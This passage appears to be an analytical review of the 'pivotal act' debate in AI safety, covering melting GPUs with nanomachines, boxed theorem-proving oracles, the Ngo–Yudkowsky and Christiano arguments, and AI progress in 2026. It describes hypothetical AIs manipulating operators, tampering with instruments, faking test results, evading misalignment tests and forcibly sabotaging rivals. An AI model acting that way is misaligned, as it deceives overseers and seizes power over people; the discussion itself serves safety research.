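Arbital's list describes the direct alternative as a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. The most discussed proposal of this kind relies on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things with atomic precision. Arbital counts nanotechnology as a pivotal act only if its operators could go straight on to one of the other acts, such as uploading people or stopping rivals.

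In one of the 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what an AI would have to do to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined the result as something like a corrected version of *Nanosystems*, the engineer Eric Drexler's book on the subject. The AI would have to discard generalisations that had worked before, find new ways of representing its questions, decide which further questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in fields where developers can't train it on a billion examples, because real tests are expensive and accurate simulations are even more so. Yudkowsky said that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could not do this because it lacks both the necessary concepts and the machinery to invent them.

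Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. If simulations were scarce, for example, they might train another narrow system to supply them. Yudkowsky answered that a shortage of examples also prevents anyone from training the system meant to generate more. They also disagreed about the history of engines. Ngo thought people had built early engines without much use of deep principles, while Yudkowsky said that steam engines didn't work until engineers understood quantities of heat. The earliest engines support Ngo's view, since Thomas Newcomen's was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. But such tinkering requires many inexpensive trials, and Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would not allow them.

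Both men expected AI to master mathematics before nanotechnology, and so far it has. In 2021 Yudkowsky could still say that AI had beaten people at Go but not at mathematics. Since then Levent Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, while nobody has built the machines that Drexler described. This fits the idea that expensive physical tests are the real obstacle, because a computer can check an attempted proof at almost no cost.

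Sceptics have attacked molecular nanotechnology for decades. Some called it unscientific because nobody had ever seen any. Yudkowsky replied in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that an idea can be neither established science nor pseudoscience. He accepted that Drexler's reasoning from known physics might contain a hidden flaw, and thought critics should look for flaws in that reasoning. An older review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found no consensus on whether the technology is feasible. Academics gave the subject little explicit attention, though they were studying DNA nanotechnology and other techniques that might lead to it.

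A more technical objection is that accurately simulating large molecules takes more computing power than any amount of cleverness could provide. The computing time that very accurate methods need grows with about the seventh power of a molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long, and one ten times as large takes ten million times as long. Defenders reply that predicting how proteins fold also looks hopeless in theory, yet AlphaFold does it for a great many real proteins. Yudkowsky recalled in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and that fewer of them said so after AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures measured in laboratories, and nothing similar exists for nanomachines.

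That lack of data is the basis of the main argument in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*. According to the paper, an AI cannot get the information it needs from unrelated experiments, so it has to try things and fail, and its operators could delay the work by years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. This is reassuring if the AI is hostile, but a friendly AI that people hoped to use would need the same years of experiments. To test whether thought could replace experiments, one commenter imagined a team of humans with a billion years to think, limited computing power and effectively no interesting experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of working out nanotechnology. He also thought the question mostly unimportant, because he expected weaker AIs to make humanity obsolete long before anyone built a mind like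 that.

### Design is not manufacture

A long comment on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected more broadly that resources and time limit pivotal acts much more than intelligence does. An AI may find a brilliant solution, but people still have to set up supply chains, factories and machines before it has any effect. Another comment compared this work to *Factorio*, a video game about building factories, in which making one material requires a second, which requires a third, and every step needs its own equipment.

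Suppose a new machine takes two years to design and eight years to build and test. Even if an AI designed it instantly, bringing it into use would still take eight years, which is a long time if the next developer is six months behind. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, since a large construction programme has suppliers and employees, and governments would notice it.

Two replies weaken the objection without removing it. First, a good designer can choose a design that existing factories can make, so design and construction time are not independent. Second, a machine that copies itself avoids most of the problem once it exists, because fifty doublings turn one device into about 10¹⁵. The remaining difficulty is making the first device. The *Factorio* comment was about this part, and predicted that the steps leading up to it would look a lot like a molecular assembly line.

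Drexler's recent predictions are more modest than the role his ideas play in these debates. He predicts in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that design will again be the bottleneck and that AI will set the pace, which contradicts the objection. But he also describes a long chain of developments to come, from the engineering of protein systems through several more generations of materials and devices. He considers the physical technologies secondary, because more ordinary advances in robotics and automated research lead in the same direction. His view gives reason to expect useful nanotechnology eventually, but no particular reason to expect it within one developer's six-month lead.

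### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" with nanomachines. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. Yudkowsky does not advocate burning them. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" of an act that would prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He added that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the smallest act that would suffice, and he could no longer deny advocating it.

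He thinks it is a bad plan because the nanomachines would have to hunt for chips in the open air all over the Earth without hurting anyone, which makes the AI needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to test other people's ideas. When someone suggests a way of aligning AI, he asks how it would align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He says it then becomes clear that the proposed system either isn't powerful enough or wouldn't be easy to align. The hope for a weak and safe AI depends on whether any pivotal act needs much less power than this.

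In a later comment, Yudkowsky specified that besides melting every chip, the nanomachines should prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development indefinitely, until somebody chose to unlock it, whereas melting the chips once would cause only a "brief spasmodic costly delay".

Readers pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and that chip designers could study what the nanomachines detect and disguise their products. A project might also spread its computing over thousands of small machines. Broadening the target would close these gaps, but the broader it became, the more it would destroy of what hospitals and supply chains run on. One reader wondered why telling an AI to destroy everything with more than a certain amount of computing power, "except humans, of course", should be dramatically easier than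 alignment itself. Defenders replied that anyone who had such machines could make further moves as rivals adapted. This is probably true, but it would amount to permanent policing rather than a single act.

Another reader expected the nearest government to arrest the team and seize the AI as soon as the chips melted. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to melt them, even with alignment solved. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a sealed-off team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than anyone safely aligning the AI. The reader doubted that Singapore could resist the major powers after destroying so much of other people's property. Someone else said Singapore would be a less tempting target if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

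### How long rebuilding would take

It is possible to estimate what a single round of destruction would achieve. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, is S₀ today and doubles every d months. Without any interference, the stock after t months is

S(t) = S₀ × 2^(t/d)

Now suppose that somebody destroys every chip today but leaves the factories alone. If few chips wear out, the factories' output over the next T months is the amount by which the stock would have grown:

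S₀ × 2^(T/d) − S₀ = S₀ × (2^(T/d) − 1)

The stock returns to its original size, S₀, when 2^(T/d) = 2, so T = d. Destroying the entire stock therefore sets the world back by one doubling time.

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This figure covers only new chips, but under steady growth the whole stock doubles at the same rate. Estimates for the whole stock give somewhat shorter doubling times. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* found that the stock tripled in 2025, a doubling time of about 7.6 months, and its *AI chip production* put growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, a doubling time of seven months. So melting all the GPUs would set the industry back by seven to nine months. In 2023, when sales were growing about sixfold a year, the same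 calculation would have given a setback of less than five months.

So much destruction achieves so little because most of the stock is new. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the last two years account for 84 per cent of all those ever made. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* confirms that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the total, and that retirements matter little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of measurement. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s.

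The delay also depends on how much computing power a dangerous AI needs. Suppose it needs an amount X, greater than today's stock. Destroying the stock now postpones the day when the world has X by

d × log₂(1 + S₀/X)

With d at nine months and X at ten times today's stock, the delay is about five weeks, because the old chips would have been only a small part of the total by then. A project that needs only 1 per cent of the old stock could start again after four days if it bought everything the factories produced.

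The model leaves out factors that could shorten or lengthen recovery. Governments might spend emergency money on new factories, the emptied data centres would be ready for the chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. But people might also react to the catastrophe by banning large AI systems. If the attackers also stopped all production for R months, and it then resumed at its previous level, recovery would take R + d months. Advanced chip factories take years to build, so attacking them would delay recovery far longer than attacking the chips, though the delay would still be limited.

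### Sabotage, threats and persuasion

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* lists four kinds of forcible act. An AI might break into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or tiny robots might destroy their hardware without directly harming anyone. The AI might also run mass media campaigns to close competitors down by legal means, or the AI's owners might demonstrate such powers and tell competitors to shut down "or else". Critch listed these acts to oppose them, so he had no reason to explain how they would end the danger for good.

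A rival can rebuild hardware that robots destroy. An attack on its data would leave it with even less to rebuild, since it would keep its chips and staff and may have copies elsewhere, but a less capable AI could carry it out. One commenter imagined an AI that took a month to find flaws in widely used software, and pointed out that this hardly implies a fast takeoff. AI systems in 2026 have real hacking abilities, and these spread quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A developer who planned to rely on superior hacking would therefore lose much of its advantage within about half a year, unless it kept improving.

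A threat works only as long as rivals believe it. The commenter who wrote about supply chains doubted that governments would give in, since states don't usually negotiate with terrorists. The threatening group would have to prove that it could carry out its threat, and do so from somewhere safe from both police raids and missiles. A group that could do this would already have something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

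People in the debate proposed persuasion as an act that might not anger governments, and it requires no factories. But a campaign that closes AI companies in the United States may have no effect on a state-funded project in China. The campaign's success would also depend on someone enforcing laws for years afterwards. A critic added that an AI able to persuade the whole world to comply would in effect make its owners a world government.

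### Time pressure after the rivals are gone

Thomas Cederborg's point about internal time pressure applies to every act in this second family, even one that works perfectly. The people who control the limited AI might have to hurry in choosing its successor's goal, for example because they distrust one another or doubt that the limited AI will stay under control for decades.

Cederborg made his second scenario, about Dave's AI, as favourable as he could. The UN Security Council authorises the AI, and a global electorate chooses the successor's goal. The AI refuses to discuss the choice, to avoid influencing it by accident. The goal with the unnoticed flaw rescales each person's preferences to have the same variance, then adds them up. A "last judge", a simulated idealised person, can also veto the outcome, but it turns out to be so anxious and so reluctant to object that it lets the plan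 go ahead.

The scenario shows that legitimacy and good safeguards don't replace the time needed to find a mistake. Because it is invented, it can't show how often such mistakes would occur. Cederborg concluded that people should start studying candidate goals now, whether or not anyone ever performs a pivotal act. Uploaded researchers would help with this problem, since a team that had stopped its rivals and had fast copies of good philosophers could do centuries of thinking in a few days. The two families of proposals therefore work better together, though a project would have to master both technologies.

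### Barten's gentler demonstration

Otto Barten, who works at the Existential Risk Observatory, argued on LessWrong in August 2025 that the traditional proposals focus too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures. If an AI melts the world's GPUs, or subtly alters them so that nobody can train an AI on them, people will want to make new ones. Unless they understand why this is forbidden, they will resent the restriction and rebel. The AI would then have to suppress humanity forever, and an AI able to do that would have many ways to prevent a rival superintelligence without interfering with chips. He concludes that the traditional act is at its core social and oppressive, and that its supporters don't say so.

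When Barten wrote, GPT-5 had disappointed many people, and some expected new kinds of AI that would need little computing power. Destroying hardware would achieve even less against such AI, as the figure of four days suggests. He proposed that an aligned AI on the verge of a fast takeoff should demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, explain the danger to the public, and then switch itself off. People would then decide whether to regulate AI and its hardware. He called this a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff).

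His criticism applies well to acts that need permanent enforcement, such as Yudkowsky's version of melting the GPUs, but less well to uploading or to a delay used to solve alignment. His own proposal is also demanding, because its developers must align an AI on the verge of superintelligence well enough that it harms nobody and switches itself off, and then give up their lead while other projects keep running. Those projects would learn from the demonstration that a fast takeoff is possible, so some might speed up before any law took effect. If governments did respond, the protection would last as long as their agreement, and nobody would have to live under the control of whichever project was first.

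### The proposals compared

| Proposal | How it reduces the danger | How long it works | What the AI must do | Main obstacle in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading researchers | Much more time to solve alignment | Permanently, if they succeed and others adopt the solution | Master neuroscience and build scanners and fast computers | No human brain emulation is close |
| Strong intelligence enhancement | Better minds work on alignment | As for uploading | Possibly nothing | Nothing near the required strength; embryo methods take about 20 years |
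| AI that does alignment research | Finds a method that all developers can use | Permanently, if it is cheap and sound | Do original research that people can trust | No reliable way to check the answer |
| Melting all GPUs once | Removes the computing power | About 7 to 9 months | Run nanomachines safely across the Earth | The nanomachines don't exist; factories replace the chips |
| Melting GPUs and policing new ones | Blocks large AI systems | As long as the policing works | The same, and outwit people who adapt | As above, and governments would resist |
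| Destroying rivals' data | Sets particular projects back | Until they restore or retrain their models | Outperform their computer security | Backups, and rivals soon catch up in hacking |
| Threats | Rivals stop out of fear | As long as they believe the threat | Give its owners power that states can't remove | Requires near-dominance already |
| Mass persuasion | Laws close rival projects | As long as states enforce them | Change opinion in every relevant country | State-funded projects abroad |
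| Barten's demonstration | The public chooses regulation | As long as the agreement holds | Approach superintelligence, harm nobody and switch off | Nobody can yet align such an AI; rivals may speed up |

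## Whether a weak and safe AI could perform one

Most proposed acts need an AI that could do enormous damage if it were misaligned. A weak pivotal act, one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform, would avoid that risk. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody has found one because none exists, and that there is no reason why one should exist.

He calls a system "passively safe" if it cannot do serious harm, whatever it tries to do. A sponge is passively safe. He compares an AI in the middle of a pivotal act to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its design keeps working.

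### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. It takes great power to prevent every other group from building a dangerous AGI. Those groups don't want anyone to stop them, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying.
2. People can't do it with the abilities they have now. If they could, they should go and do it today and not wait for AI.
3. The AI must therefore do things that its developers could not have worked out for themselves.
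4. An AI that can do such things can also do great harm, so its weakness doesn't make it safe.

It helps to put these claims on a scale, although ability doesn't really have a single dimension. Let h be the most that people can do without AI, s the ability of the most capable AI that is still passively safe, and p the least ability that is enough for a pivotal act. A weak pivotal act that has to wait for AI exists if

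h < p ≤ s

People can't stop every AI project today, which shows that a pivotal act takes more than human ability, but not how capable an AI can be while remaining safe. Chess programs and AlphaFold are far better than any human at what they do, and both are harmless, so an AI can safely have some abilities well above the human level. The argument that a weak and safe AI couldn't perform a pivotal act therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the abilities needed for one always come with dangerous ones.

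Yudkowsky defends that claim by noting that nobody can train an AI to drive red cars well but not blue ones, because whatever method training finds for red cars will also work for blue ones. He thinks designing nanomachines and outwitting people have more in common than they seem to. His claim is about the first systems that present methods will produce, in the few months or years before other groups catch up. He doesn't say that a harmless specialist is impossible in principle, and he thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

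The advice to go and do it today also doesn't account for cost. People know how to check software for security holes, for example, but they can't afford to have experts examine every program in the world. An AI could make a big difference by doing familiar work cheaply, even if it had no ideas that its developers couldn't have had themselves.

Yudkowsky sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks even this is out of reach because developers can experiment freely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then hope that what they learned still holds the first time they run a stronger one. They can't rehearse the act either, since people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all the GPUs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically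 a Book Review*, well-meaning developers with a lead would have to use their AI before somebody less careful builds one that destroys the world, while keeping their own from growing into one that does.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Arbital's clearest example of an AI that is safe but useless is an oracle for mathematical proofs. Its developers seal an AI, perhaps a superintelligent one, inside a box and give it a precisely stated theorem. The AI looks for a proof, and a simple, trusted program checks the result. The developers learn only whether the proof is valid and never read it, so the AI can't use it to pass them a persuasive message.

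The AI can't lie about a theorem if the checker works and the axioms are consistent, because a false statement has no valid proof. It can only withhold a proof it has found. It can therefore convey at most one bit of information per theorem, so twenty theorems convey about as much as four letters of text. It is hard to see how the AI could do much harm if the box holds, but also how anyone could save the world with a list of which theorems have proofs.

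Richard Ngo raised a less restricted version in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the first of the MIRI conversations. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it didn't. He added that if machine-readable proofs were enough for a pivotal act, finding a way to produce them would "immediately trump everything else" as a direction for research. If aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory, he would try to build a shallow mind that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns and could search very deeply through combinations of them. Such a mind might never need to think about itself or the world.

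In April 2022 the LessWrong user azsantosk took up the challenge in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, which quotes these remarks. Theorems might help in a few obvious ways, but each has a problem.

One candidate pivotal act is to prove that important software has no flaws. This is realistic on a small scale, since researchers proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Flawless software everywhere would make it much harder for an AI to break into other people's computers. But it wouldn't stop a careless laboratory from training an AI on its own computers, which it is authorized to use.

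Another proposal is to prove that a particular AI is safe. Somebody would first have to write a mathematical definition of safety that covered people, harm and the physical world. The proof would guarantee only that the AI met the definition, so a mistake in the definition could still be fatal.

A third option is to state an engineering problem as a theorem, such as the claim that some arrangement of atoms has certain properties. The proof could then contain a design for a useful machine. But to use the design, people would have to take it out of the box and build it. The AI would then be designing physical devices, without the restriction that made it safe.

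A world-saving theorem could still exist. Few people had looked for one by 2022, and nobody then had a machine that could prove very hard theorems on request.

### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky's favourite measure of what a pivotal act requires is the task of getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate and then stop, without doing anything destructive along the way. The strawberries must be identical at the cellular level, but not necessarily at the molecular level. He chose this task because it involves no disputed moral questions but still needs a very capable AI that does only what its developers asked.

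A strawberry with a volume of 15 cubic centimetres contains about 15 million cells, if each cell is about a tenth of a millimetre across. A machine that placed a thousand living cells a second, each in the right position and state, would take about four hours to make one copy, and the first cells would be changing the whole time. No existing technology comes close to doing this. To make such a copy, an AI would have to invent biotechnology or nanotechnology of roughly the kind that the more physical pivotal acts require.

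The developers would also have to give the AI a goal about the strawberries themselves. An AI with a goal about its instrument readings might find it easier to tamper with the microscope so that it showed two identical strawberries when there were none.

Getting the AI to stop is hard. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the strawberries match. It could raise this to 99.9 per cent by building a better microscope, and a little further by guarding the plate against anyone who might disturb it. An AI that wants to be as certain as possible will always find more to do, even when the task is small. To stop, the AI would need to accept a good enough level of certainty and let people switch it off.

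If developers could pass this test, they could probably also get an AI to carry out a limited pivotal act that depends on advanced engineering. The reverse is less clear, because an AI could help to solve alignment, or help governments to agree on a treaty, without assembling anything from cells. The strawberry task is a good measure of pivotal acts only if the easiest of them is about as hard as copying a strawberry, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is.

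### Plans without goals

Ngo hoped for an AI that would understand the world much better than people do but be much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them for a long time. He argued that humans combine intelligence with ambition because their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and gained by winning power over one another, while science played almost no part in their evolution. It should therefore be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world.

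Ngo later opened a written version of his case by observing that AIs had met several of the field's grand challenges while being much less general than people had expected.

Yudkowsky accepted much of what Ngo said about evolution but drew the opposite conclusion. Natural selection favored humans who were good at chipping stone tools and scheming against rivals, and the genes that helped with those tasks turned out to be enough for nuclear physics, even though building nuclear reactors was never selected for. An AI trained hard enough on science might likewise turn out to be good at scheming.

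Ngo then suggested an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to decide whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be somewhat safer. But the same program would produce plans for the actual world if somebody described the actual world to it as the hypothetical situation. In his view, any powerful search through possible futures for actions that lead to a chosen result is dangerous because some of those actions work by deceiving or killing people, and it makes little difference whether the machine or a person carries out the plan.

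Ngo asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating whoever would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI is lethal if it designs nanosystems and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

Yudkowsky's answer is convincing for a design that nobody can understand, such as a long string of DNA, but less so for a plan that people can read and reject. He replied separately to that case, saying he could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He asked why, if a plan is simple enough for people to judge, they hadn't already thought of it.

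Yudkowsky and Ngo also discussed whether an AI that does science is more dangerous than one that does mathematics. Yudkowsky thought so because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning. Ngo saw these as matters of degree, and said an AI could study a file of results from a particle collider without knowing much about people or about itself. Yudkowsky allowed that this might be less dangerous than doing experiments, but said any pivotal act would require more than that.

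Ngo also described AIs that do excellent work for a few days and then lose track of what they are doing, because nobody has trained them to work for longer. Yudkowsky already counted such limits among the sensible precautions, but he doubted that they would hold reliably. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled passages of about 4,000. His larger complaint was that nobody had told him what to do with an AI after weakening it. He compared the problem to building a rock, which would be very safe but could not save the world.

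### The weak acts people have suggested

Ngo gave three examples when pressed. The first was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than having an AI design nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. It would make more sense for anyone able to align such an AI to first use a less demanding one for some other pivotal act.

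Ngo's second example was monitoring every AGI project in the world. Yudkowsky replied that governments would not agree to monitoring strict enough to work. He added that the AI would contribute very little, since if monitoring could solve the problem, people could start monitoring without the AI.

The third was to give world leaders convincing arguments for restricting AI. Yudkowsky considered superhuman persuasion "just about the worst domain to try to align", because an AI that can talk leaders into anything can also talk its operators into anything. In *AGI Ruin* he considered a milder version, in which GPT-4 makes scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, and said that this would be cool but would not stop a careless laboratory six months later.

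His replies to monitoring and persuasion assume that an AI's arguments would be either too weak to matter or too powerful to resist. But an AI could also help by, for example, finding clear evidence of danger that officials could check for themselves. This might fail for political reasons, but it would not require aligning an AI that is highly skilled at manipulating people.

A reader of the conversation proposed an AI that designs nanomachines but knows only physics and chemistry. Its developers would hide the facts about human biology and society that it would need for a takeover, and test its designs in simulations and sealed laboratories. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, an AI that designs nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, by specialised instinct and without any general ability to learn. He called it one of the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance, but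 he did not know how to build it or expect it to come first. Because such an AI wouldn't know what a person is, it would also be difficult to ask it for machines that melt chips and leave people alone.

Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but admitted that he should think more about which acts he was willing to defend. When Nate Soares of MIRI moderated a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he identified two underlying disagreements: whether general ability quickly turns a harmless AI into a dangerous one, and how easily politics or harmless AI could end the acute risk period. Ngo had chosen to focus on how minds work, which he knew better than geopolitics. So the dialogues, which people often cite on weak pivotal acts, are much more about what makes an AI dangerous than about how much power a pivotal act needs.

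### Whether the AI would have to govern the world

Some critics accept that a pivotal act takes great power, and argue that it also takes more alignment than Yudkowsky asks for. A limited task was appealing because the AI wouldn't need to understand everything people value. But if the AI has to stop every dangerous project for decades, it must decide which computers to allow, what to do about countries that refuse inspection, and how much harm to accept in stopping them. Making these decisions for the whole world amounts to governing it, and an AI would need something close to a complete understanding of human values to govern well.

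Long enforcement also leaves more time for mistakes. Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance each year of making a catastrophic misjudgement. A one-year task then has a 95 per cent chance of ending safely, but a thirty-year task has only a 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, chance. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent over thirty years, the developers would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.17 per cent.

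One answer is that enforcing a single rule is a much smaller task than governing. Nuclear inspectors check what countries do with uranium without running their schools or setting their taxes. This limited role works because most governments accept the inspections and deal with violations themselves. An AI that had to impose a rule on unwilling governments would need to anticipate and overcome their resistance, so it could not keep to one narrow subject for long.

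Another answer is to let people make the difficult decisions while the AI obeys. This requires less of the AI but depends on the virtue of whoever controls it, so it has the same moral hazard as a Task AGI. Like Barten's criticism of melting the GPUs, this objection is strongest against permanent bans imposed by force, and much weaker against uploading researchers or a short pause to finish solving alignment.

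Yudkowsky raised similar questions about other people's plans. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked what violence countries would face if they refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the drones. A world regulator would face these questions too, but it could use many people's judgement and would not have to put all of its own judgement into a machine.

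### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano rejected the search for a decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, he thought aligned AIs could greatly reduce the danger from powerful AI without any one of their actions being pivotal. He agreed that powerful AI could permanently disempower humanity, that there might be little time between weak and very strong systems, and that a policy of not building them would be hard to achieve.

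Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research and convincingly demonstrate the risk of unaligned AI. They could also consume what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively, such as insecure computers, easy profits and inventions nobody has made yet. If aligned AIs had already secured the computers and made the inventions, a new hostile AI would find much less to exploit.

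Christiano also doubted that a single AI would ever face an otherwise unchanged world. He thought slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research before anyone had one that could build nanotechnology. He expected early systems to carry out big technical projects by training on small tasks with quick feedback and then combining what they had learned, at first with many people involved. If so, even copying a strawberry might take a large project in which no single AI could do the whole job.

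Faster research doesn't automatically help, however. Suppose that alignment would take A years at the present pace and dangerous AI would take C years, and that AI makes alignment research a times as fast and other AI research c times as fast. Alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c, or equivalently a/c > A/C

If alignment needs thirty years of research and dangerous AI only ten, AI must speed up alignment research more than three times as much as capabilities research for alignment to be solved first. If it makes both ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after one year and alignment after three. Christiano recognised that AI would speed up both, and argued that this undermines the idea of a sudden leap to lethal AI before AI has given any help with alignment. But AI must speed up alignment more than capabilities, and nothing in his list guarantees that it will.

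Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people could check an AI's work. Christiano thought that in almost every field, recognising a good solution is much easier than producing one, so people could use research they couldn't have done themselves. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that nothing an AI produces can both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before acting on it. He regarded such an output as another form of weak pivotal act.

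Christiano's rule fits ordinary engineering, where designs fail because of mistakes, but it fits less well when the designer may be trying to deceive. A reviewer looking for a hidden weakness in a large program has to search all of it, while the author only has to hide one weakness well. Checking the system may still be easier than designing it, but people can't assume it is easy.

Yudkowsky thought that building an AI powerful enough for a decisive act would almost certainly kill everyone, yet he considered the act more realistic than persuading governments. Christiano's best argument was that a strong international policy would be an unusual success by historical standards but was still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was. He also pointed out that power great enough to restrict the world's computers would let its holder dictate a new world order, and that governments would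 be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He said that preferring a decisive act required extreme confidence about how governments work, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough to justify that confidence.

### What the AI of 2026 changes

Machines can now do much of what Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about in 2021. The system that proved the Riemann hypothesis resembles the theorem-proving oracle in one respect, because a simple program can check its work. The acute risk period continues, as one would expect if theorems alone are not enough to end it. The proof also shows that an AI can far surpass human mathematicians without causing a catastrophe, so s is well above h, at least in mathematics.

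However, it came from a different kind of machine than the one Ngo had described, which perhaps understood only mathematics. Claude is a general system that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the first AI to be very good at one difficult thing will be good at many.

The LessWrong user lc was less favourable in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, written that spring, before the proof. In lc's view, the claim about red and blue cars had turned out to be wrong in the way that matters. AI companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and those skills improved much faster than the rest. If training generalised as well as Yudkowsky said, lc argued, the companies could have trained their models on mathematics alone.

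Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that training for one skill can push a model a little ahead of its general level, but that the large improvements between generations affect nearly every skill at once, so models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers. He added that the skills improving fastest were software development and AI research, which safety researchers would most like AIs to be bad at. Both men seem partly right. Companies can influence which skills come first, but they choose ones that are profitable and easy to score, and good judgement about alignment is neither.

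lc also doubted that useful AI has to do things that people can't understand. The AIs lc used for computer security could test dozens of possible attacks overnight, but as of about April lc could still have followed every step. This is the kind of help that the advice to go and do it today leaves out, where the AI does work that people understand but have no time for. November's proof was different. Someone who read a thousand lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need eight and a half years to get through its 17 million lines. Mathematicians can trust it anyway because a computer has checked it, a safeguard that alignment research lacks.

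AIs have begun to work on alignment too. One of lc's commenters thought that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated research on making AI more capable, partly because many safety experiments need less computing power. One of their examples was an AI that discovered better ways to attack language models, which helps researchers find weaknesses. Habryka replied that this was not the kind of work needed to align a superintelligence. Whether the ratio a/c is above or below one therefore depends on which research is counted, and the total number of AI researchers or experiments isn't enough to determine it.

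The record of predictions is also mixed. In one of their later conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a descendant of GPT-3 with the same design and more training would write correct scientific papers within a few years. Yudkowsky answered "largely nope". He could imagine a system that did science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he would have been surprised to see it. He thought a system that succeeded would probably have been trained past the point where shallowness kept it safe.

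That last opinion makes his position hard to test, because it implies that AIs that fail at science are too shallow for a pivotal act and those that succeed are no longer passively safe. lc similarly complained that *AGI Ruin* relies mostly on words such as "powerful" and "dangerous level" without saying where the danger begins. By December 2026 AIs were making major discoveries in mathematics and doing a good deal of AI research, and none had tried to kill everyone. On Yudkowsky's account, they must still be too weak to do it, and their good behaviour so far is little evidence of how their successors will behave. Christiano's supporters can reply that AIs below the lethal level have already done more useful work than *AGI Ruin* led its readers to expect.

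The companies hope to stay below that level by making each model only slightly more capable than the last and improving their safety methods as they go. One of lc's commenters warned that danger may not rise steadily even when capability does. Several models in a row might pass every test, and the next, though only slightly more capable, might be the first able to fake its results and tamper with the training of its successors. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's tests for misalignment rely on its models being too weak to hide it, and that this assumption was becoming less reliable. If so, developers could lose the chance to use a safe AI without realizing it at the time.

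## What the capability would reveal about timing, speed and regulation

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2022 that a developer whose AI could perform a pivotal act should treat that ability as evidence about the world. He was replying to Critch in the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, and he agreed that founding a company to perform such an act might be a bad idea. But few possible futures ever put anyone in a position to stop all competing AI projects, so a developer in that position is in what Alexander called "a small and unusual fraction of world-branches", and can ask what those futures tend to have in common.

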